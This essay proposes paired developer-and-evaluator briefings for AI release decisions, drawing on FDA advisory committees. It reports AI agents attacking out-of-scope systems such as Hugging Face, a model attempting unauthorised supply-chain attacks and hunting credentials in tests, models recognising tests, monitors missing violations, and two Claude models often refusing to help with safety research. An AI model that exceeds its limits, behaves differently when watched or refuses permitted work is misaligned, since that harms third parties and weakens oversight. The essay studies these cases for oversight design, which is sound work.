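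The claim that the incident was an outlier matters most for deciding whether to trust OpenAI's systems, but the investigators were not allowed to test it. OpenAI's own report gives reasons to doubt it. Agents had set up a similar message board during training in May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to related activity in the same kind of test, and they advised that the test could continue. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI also reported that the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for customers. Those experiments were preliminary, and the effectiveness of safeguards was also outside the investigators' scope.

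A reader still learns more from the two reports together than from either alone. Only OpenAI could describe the missed warnings and the damage to its own systems after 13 July. The investigators quoted the agents at length, while *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem*, a commentary, complained that OpenAI's report has almost none of the models' own words. METR had called for much deeper investigations of such incidents, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned fixes would work. It acknowledged that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

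### Opposite results on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the model's system card, a report published by the developer, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. The evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra and 73 with Sol. If both models did the same number of tasks, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

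On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software to get into the systems of those who rely on it.

In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour only about 6 times per 10,000 tasks, and Sol about 13 times. In AISI's simulation, which set a difficult cybersecurity task modelled on that summer's incidents, Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. Both results could be right, because the tests were so different. A more capable model may behave better in daily use but be more likely to attempt an attack when it gets stuck, if only because it knows how to carry one out.

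The instructions may also have affected the results. The critical essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites a rate of up to 12 percent when it was unclear whether the internet was off limits. A company that wants Astra for routine programming should give more weight to OpenAI's simulation, while someone who plans to have it work unsupervised on a hard security problem should worry more about AISI's.

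The meaning of OpenAI's measure is also disputed. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, told readers not to be reassured when particular kinds of misbehaviour fall to almost zero. Transformer reported that he thought OpenAI might be "papering over specific problems" without changing the tendencies behind them. This resembles the argument over aducanumab, a drug that clearly removed plaque but might not have helped patients. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem in the system card, where it discusses how a model's awareness of being tested limits the results. But Greenblatt's explanation is also unproven, since a real improvement would lower the same numbers.

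Even the count of misbehaviour depends on which cases are included. According to the essay critical of OpenAI, the less serious flags were almost exactly as common with Astra as with Sol. Socket, which sells software security, says Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. A decision-maker who saw only that serious cases had halved would have too favourable a picture.

OpenAI and outside testers agreed about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model, also found a sharp increase in ability. This agreement is perhaps unsurprising, since a developer gains little by understating what its product can do and both sides can check whether an attack worked.

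### Outside results in the developer's own document

Transformer described AISI's findings within days of the launch, but AISI published its own post more than three weeks later. In the meantime, people deciding whether to use Astra had OpenAI's full case and much less of AISI's.

This is a general weakness of publishing outside tests through a system card. The reader gets evidence from both the developer and the evaluator, but the developer writes the account of both and decides how much space the evaluator's result gets and what appears next to it. The FDA equivalent would be an advisory committee that saw the agency statisticians' work only as a few paragraphs in the sponsor's briefing document.

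A separate report by the tester solves much of this problem, because readers can compare the tester's results with the developer's account without relying on the developer's summary of them. Irregular published such a report on Astra, and AISI published one on its tests of four models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, but two Claude models often refused to help with it.

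The evaluator can also have something to explain. In 2026, UK AISI tested seven models over 122 runs and found that agents had acted outside the limits it had intended. In its own account, OpenAI attributed two unauthorised actions to GPT-5.6 Sol. It pointed out that the agents had not received clear rules on using the internet, which AISI had also named as a possible cause. The two accounts agree on this point even though it is embarrassing for AISI, which is a good sign. It would still be unwise to treat an evaluator as neutral about a test it designed.

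Evaluators have gained some freedom to publish. METR noted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the participating companies had no right to approve the text. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some of its reports for review and approval. But METR warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

### Reports without a decision

No outside body had to act on any of these pairs of reports. Anthropic's pilot concerned models that were already on sale. OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack a month before the two reports appeared. OpenAI did have a decision to make about Astra, and AISI had tested the model beforehand, but OpenAI decided alone and published its case on its own schedule.

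This makes it hard to judge how well the pairs would work when a company has more at stake. A company can easily give generous access and redact little when a bad review would only embarrass it. If the same review could delay a product worth billions, the company would have much more reason to narrow the questions, choose the transcripts and argue over the wording. An FDA sponsor has those incentives at every meeting but mostly cannot act on them, because the agency already has the data and writes its own text.

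## Drawing up a paired briefing for an AI deployment decision

The FDA can keep a drug off the market, holds the patient-level data, works to a deadline, and applies a legal standard to a product that stays the same after approval. A US developer doesn't need anyone's approval to release an AI model, so the parties to a paired briefing before a release have to agree on substitutes for most of these conditions.

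### What the rules and pledges of 2026 require

Illinois comes closest to requiring a second account. Its SB 315 covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far third-party evaluators took part (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The developer writes all of this, so readers may see an evaluator's doubts only in the developer's words.

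From January 2028, an independent auditor must also check each year whether the developer complies with the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports. Illinois will therefore have a public document written by someone other than the developer. But an annual audit can come months after a release, and it covers compliance rather than whether a particular model is ready.

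California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require published safety frameworks and transparency reports, much as Illinois does, but they do not require independent audits. A registry of auditors, the subject of a California bill, could help people find a qualified second author, but it would not by itself require anyone to commission a report.

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. Each company promised to work with an external auditor or evaluator on "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from both the internal teams and the outside auditors. This is the most useful part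 of the accord for a paired briefing, because it would put two accounts in front of the same readers. But the accord does not tie the reports to a release. It also creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

The federal government has a voluntary, confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, the most advanced AI models, under an executive order of 2 June. The AI policy group ARI published a coalition letter asking the President to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers write or who reads it.

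| Measure | What outsiders write | Does it require a second account before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly compliance audit, from 2028 | No |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing compulsory | No |
| White House accord | Assessments of a company's controls | No |
| Federal review framework | Unknown | No, since taking part is voluntary |
| Companies' pledges to embed evaluators | Whatever each company and evaluator agree | No |

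Evaluators sometimes publish in time anyway. METR released a summary of its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report. Evaluators can therefore already publish a short second account on release day, but they would need to start earlier to have a thorough one ready by then.

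### Published proposals, and doubts about them

Many proposals start from the safety case, a structured argument by the developer that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and hard to review.

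*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes the closest thing to a paired briefing. A group of outside experts would write a "risk case" against the system, and the evaluators would read it beside the developer's safety case. Regulators would pay for this work so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The argument comes from research on industrial accidents, where safety arguments often left out an important danger and assessors did not notice. The paper cites FDA advisory committees as a model for the discussion, in particular their outside experts, public participation, public record and formal vote.

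Someone writing a risk case has to argue against the system, whereas an FDA reviewer may agree with the sponsor. A writer who must oppose the system will search harder for problems, but may also make a minor problem look serious. It seems better to let the second briefing's writer agree with the developer, provided that the briefing also contains the strongest honest case against release.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers could then compare the documents claim by claim. But a developer can omit its most doubtful claim, so the evaluator needs the right to add claims.

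Others have asked whether the FDA is a suitable model. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws lessons from the agency for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. The AI Now Institute (2024) thinks the FDA's approach translates best to particular applications, where testing for safety and effectiveness is feasible, and fears that the problems of applying it to the underlying model may be intractable. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful and recommends that governments prepare for approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the approach would transfer simply, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product they were approving.

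These doubts count more against approval than against a briefing, since a panel can give useful advice about a model that nobody can prove safe. The same is true of the legal objection in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that compulsory approval of a tool for producing speech looks like unconstitutional prior restraint. Nobody restrains a company that publishes two documents and then makes its own decision. The objection would matter if the government could block the release. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wanted the government to have that power when he called for compulsory third-party testing in June.

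### Naming the decision, the decider and the readers

Everyone at an FDA meeting knows that the agency will decide and which product the decision concerns. For an AI model, the organiser should write down who will decide, and on what, before anyone drafts a briefing. Clymer and colleagues suggest a good definition of the decision, which covers the whole system (including monitoring software and the people who operate it), the setting in which it will run, and how long the decision holds. "Release of Model X to paying customers for six months, with these safeguards" is much easier to judge than "release of Model X".

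The decision may also come before a public launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. An organiser who waited for the launch would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

For now, the company will usually decide whether to release a model. The independent board committee promised in the accord is a natural choice to make that decision. Because directors owe duties to shareholders and may know little about AI, an outside panel should also read the documents and advise the committee in public. The company can partly make up for the missing legal power by promising not to release the model before the panel has met and to explain any departure from its advice. A large customer, such as a government department, could go further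 and refuse to buy a model that comes without both documents.

It would be a bad sign if the company announced a launch date before the panel had its briefing papers, because the company would probably have already made the decision that members were advising on.

### Choosing and paying the second author

The FDA has permanent reviewers whose salaries do not depend on the sponsor, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators from a handful of small organisations, most of them non-profits. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings.

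Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, would have trouble meeting these conditions. It belongs to the consultancy Accenture. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Faculty may still do good technical work, but it should not write the only account besides Anthropic's.

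METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which shows that an evaluator can get funding from sources other than developers. But donations are unlikely to cover every important release by every company. Developers could instead pay a fixed fee into a common fund before each review, and someone other than the developer, such as the panel's chair, could choose the evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that funding, access and reporting lines are all unsettled, so there is still time to arrange this.

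Money would not immediately solve the shortage of evaluators. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned a team of six to OpenAI for four months. Good evaluators would become even scarcer if the AI companies barred them from working at two laboratories at the same time, which the companies have discussed doing to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

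It makes sense to hold fewer reviews and reserve full paired briefings for cases where a model has a new dangerous ability, the developer relies on an untested safeguard, or the developer wants to let agents work with much less supervision. For minor updates, a short statement of what has changed is enough.

Any capture of the evaluators would become visible only gradually, so an organiser should watch whether evaluators that publish awkward findings are invited back, and whether the agreed scope of their work shrinks after a critical report.

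### Fixing access to models, logs and raw results

FDA reviewers have the patient-level data because the sponsor must submit it, while an AI evaluator has whatever its contract provides. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The company admits the comparison is imperfect, and the biggest difference is probably that a regulator sends the bank examiner.

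METR has unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026, on narrower terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get much less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The projects are short, assessors have no access to internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR wanted to survey misbehaviour broadly, but the first phase covers a single large training run.

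One term of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is worth copying with a change. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. The change would be to have the assessor also name the topic, so that panel members know what is missing and can ask the company why it refused.

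For a paired briefing, the second author needs at least:

- the version of the model that the developer plans to release, with and without its safeguards
- a complete list of the tests the developer ran, including abandoned ones
- raw results and logs, from which the evaluator draws its own sample
- private interviews with staff.

The list of tests matters most, because it shows when results are missing. A senior employee of the developer should sign it. On the first page of its briefing, the evaluator should list every request that the developer refused.

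Interviews work only if staff feel able to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, their former colleagues will probably be more careful about talking to evaluators. Written permission to answer any question within the agreed scope would help.

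Companies also have legitimate reason to worry about security. METR disclosed two incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and using its equipment.

An easy way to check the evaluator's access is to trace the figures in the evaluator's document to their sources. If nearly all of them also appear in the developer's document, the evaluator has probably commented on the evidence without testing it.

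### Setting the order of writing and the freeze date

A year-long review like the FDA's would be too slow for most AI releases. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and was evaluating Opus 5.5 by September. The June executive order calls for about a month of access before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

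A month is enough to test and describe the final version only if the evaluator already knows the system. The embedded evaluators should therefore do most of their work during training and keep the last month for the model the company wants to release. The timetable below is a suggestion for that month.

| Days before the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | The developer freezes the model and its safeguards, and the evaluator begins its final tests |
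| 22 | The evaluator lodges its main findings with the panel's chair |
| 21 | The developer submits its document, and the evaluator can now read it |
| 10 | The evaluator submits its document, and the developer gets two days to list factual errors |
| 7 | Both documents, the list of errors and the evaluator's answers go to the panel |
| 3 | The public versions appear together |
| 0 | The panel meets |

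The evaluator reports its findings on day 22, before it has seen how the developer presents the evidence. FDA reviewers don't have this protection. The developer sees the evaluator's text only when it is finished, and can correct facts in public but cannot negotiate over the conclusions. After aducanumab, preventing that negotiation seems more important than keeping the evaluator from seeing the developer's presentation early.

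The objection that models change after review is a strong one. An approved tablet stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, and users may find ways around its safeguards. The frozen version should have a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The panel should also agree in advance which changes reopen the review, such as further training, weaker monitoring or a larger group of users. Illinois already uses "substantially modified" as a trigger for a new transparency report.

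The fingerprint does not show whether people have changed how they use the model. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring and to revoke a certification when new evidence undermines it. For a voluntary panel, an expiry date is the practical substitute, because the developer must then return with evidence from actual use. The briefing no longer supports the decision if the released version does not match the fingerprint, or if the evaluator's results turn out to concern an earlier version.

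### Choosing a format and showing dissent

Two separate documents are the better choice for a first attempt, but both authors can still use the same numbered list of claims. Apollo and OpenAI have agreed on four that would serve well:

1. Training did not give the model incentives to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
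4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Each document should begin with a two-page summary of where its author stands on every claim.

FDA reviewers have legal protection for their written conclusions, whereas an evaluator's employees usually depend on their own managers for that protection. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators show where they differ from one another and from the company's staff. A panel can make this practical by letting anyone on either team send a short signed memo directly to the chair. The developer's employees may write the most valuable memos, since they know which tests the company argued about, but they are also the least likely to send one because they would risk their jobs. Illinois will require large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, but those reports will go to the company rather than to a panel.

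If someone resigns after the release and publishes an objection that the panel never saw, the organiser should find out whether that person knew about the memos.

### Wording the question and recording the vote

The FDA bases its questions on a legal standard of safety and effectiveness. There is no agreed equivalent standard for AI, and tests of AI models provide weaker evidence than a good clinical trial. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test's results beyond the particular settings of that test.

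A question about benefits and risks is also harder to answer for AI. Patients who take a drug bear most of its risks and get most of its benefits. A company that uses a coding agent gets the benefit, but the agent may attack someone who never agreed to its use. The question should therefore specify whose losses members need to count.

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set a lower maximum acceptable probability for more severe harms. A possible starting point for defining the most severe harms is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which defines catastrophic risk partly by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. But no panel can reliably tell a 0.1 percent chance of such an event from a 0.5 percent chance.

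Even for ordinary misbehaviour, showing that the rate is below a low limit takes a lot of testing. Suppose the question is whether an agent exceeds its instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 independent tasks without a violation (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So it takes about 3,000 clean tasks to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the limit. By the same reasoning, 300 clean tasks support only a limit of 1 in 100. These figures assume that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

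A workable question might be, "With the safeguards described, does the evidence support releasing this version to these customers for six months?" Members could all answer at the same time, choosing yes, no or uncertain, and record their confidence and what evidence would change their minds. "Is the model safe?" would be a much worse question, because one member may think it refers to insulting users and another to helping someone make bioweapons.

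The organiser should publish the draft question when the developer freezes the model, so that both authors write about the same decision. If members' explanations of their votes show that two people who voted yes had different customers or safeguards in mind, the chair should clarify the question and hold the vote again.

### Publishing the decision with reasons

US law makes the FDA's committee papers public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has done the opposite with its AI reviews. AI companies have also been slow to give up control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' anonymous sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October.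 Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic agreed that it could not veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material. This is a good rule for a paired briefing. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, where evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish. A document that the developer can suppress should not count as the second account, even if its author is an expert.

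Some secrecy is necessary, since nobody should publish a working method for defeating a safeguard. The public can still learn how often the safeguard failed, how much skill the attack took and whether the developer has fixed the problem. Panel members should see the full text and check that the redactions do not hide the reasons for a negative finding. If most of the redactions fall on unfavourable results, the panel should say so in its advice.

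The decider should then publish one page with the decision, the vote, any conditions and the expiry date. If the decision goes against the panel's vote, the page should include a response to the majority's main reason. A company that announces only that it "consulted independent experts" has probably not followed this process.

### A hypothetical issue table

In this invented example, a developer wants to release Model H, a coding agent, to business customers. An assistant to the panel, who works for neither author, has put the main disputes on one page.

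| Issue | Developer's claim | Evaluator's finding | Kind of disagreement | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within instructions | 4 serious violations in 20,000 ordinary coding tasks (0.02%) | 9 in 300 hard security tasks (3%) | Choice of analysis | Which tasks will customers give it? |
| Awareness of tests | Good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use | The model suspected a test in 40 of 200 sampled records | Broken blinding | How far should members discount the tests? |
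| Monitoring | The monitor caught 95 of 100 planted violations | It caught 62 of 100 that the evaluator designed | Choice of analysis | Which set is more like real misbehaviour? |
| Internal incidents | 2 | 11, including failed attempts | Counting of harms | Do failed attempts matter here? |
| Internal logs | No sign of other incidents | Logs for the first month are incomplete | Missing data | Can the release wait for an explanation? |
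| Timing | Release now and monitor | Wait six weeks for tests with customers' own tools | Amount of evidence | Which mistake would be worse? |

The second row counts as broken blinding because a model that recognises a test causes much the same problem as a patient who guesses which treatment he is getting.

Members can use the first row to estimate which tasks would produce the most violations. Suppose customers run 10,000 tasks a week, including 100 hard security tasks. If the test rates carry over to real use, the 9,900 ordinary tasks will produce about 2 serious violations (9,900 × 0.0002) and the security tasks another 3 (100 × 0.03). One percent of the work would then account for about 60 percent of the violations. Both authors' figures can be right, and members still have to judge whether customers need the agent for that 1 percent.

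The third row determines how many violations go unnoticed. The monitor would miss about one a month at the developer's detection rate of 95 percent, but nearly two a week at the evaluator's 62 percent. The dispute over detection rates deserves far more of the meeting than the difference between 2 and 11 incidents, which printing both definitions can settle beforehand.

The panel might reasonably support release for ordinary coding and advise against unsupervised security work until the monitor improves. Members could not give that advice by answering a single yes-or-no question about "releasing Model H", so the organiser should ask about the two uses separately.

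### If AI models draft both documents

Both authors will probably use AI to write text and read logs, as METR and Redwood did after the Hugging Face attack. If the two authors use the same model, or models with similar training, they could miss the same problem or repeat the same false statement. Readers would then mistake a shared error for independent confirmation.

If each author misses a certain flaw 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 1 percent of the time. If half of each author's misses instead come from a blind spot that their AI models share, both miss it a little over 5 percent of the time, even though each author alone is as accurate as before. Nobody knows the true figures for briefing documents.

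Each author should disclose which models it used and for what. The evaluator should avoid using the model under review and preferably use one from another company, though models from different companies may also share weaknesses. People should check a random sample of the original records by hand before seeing the AI's summary. The organiser can plant a few known errors in a practice file to see whether both authors' tools miss the same ones.
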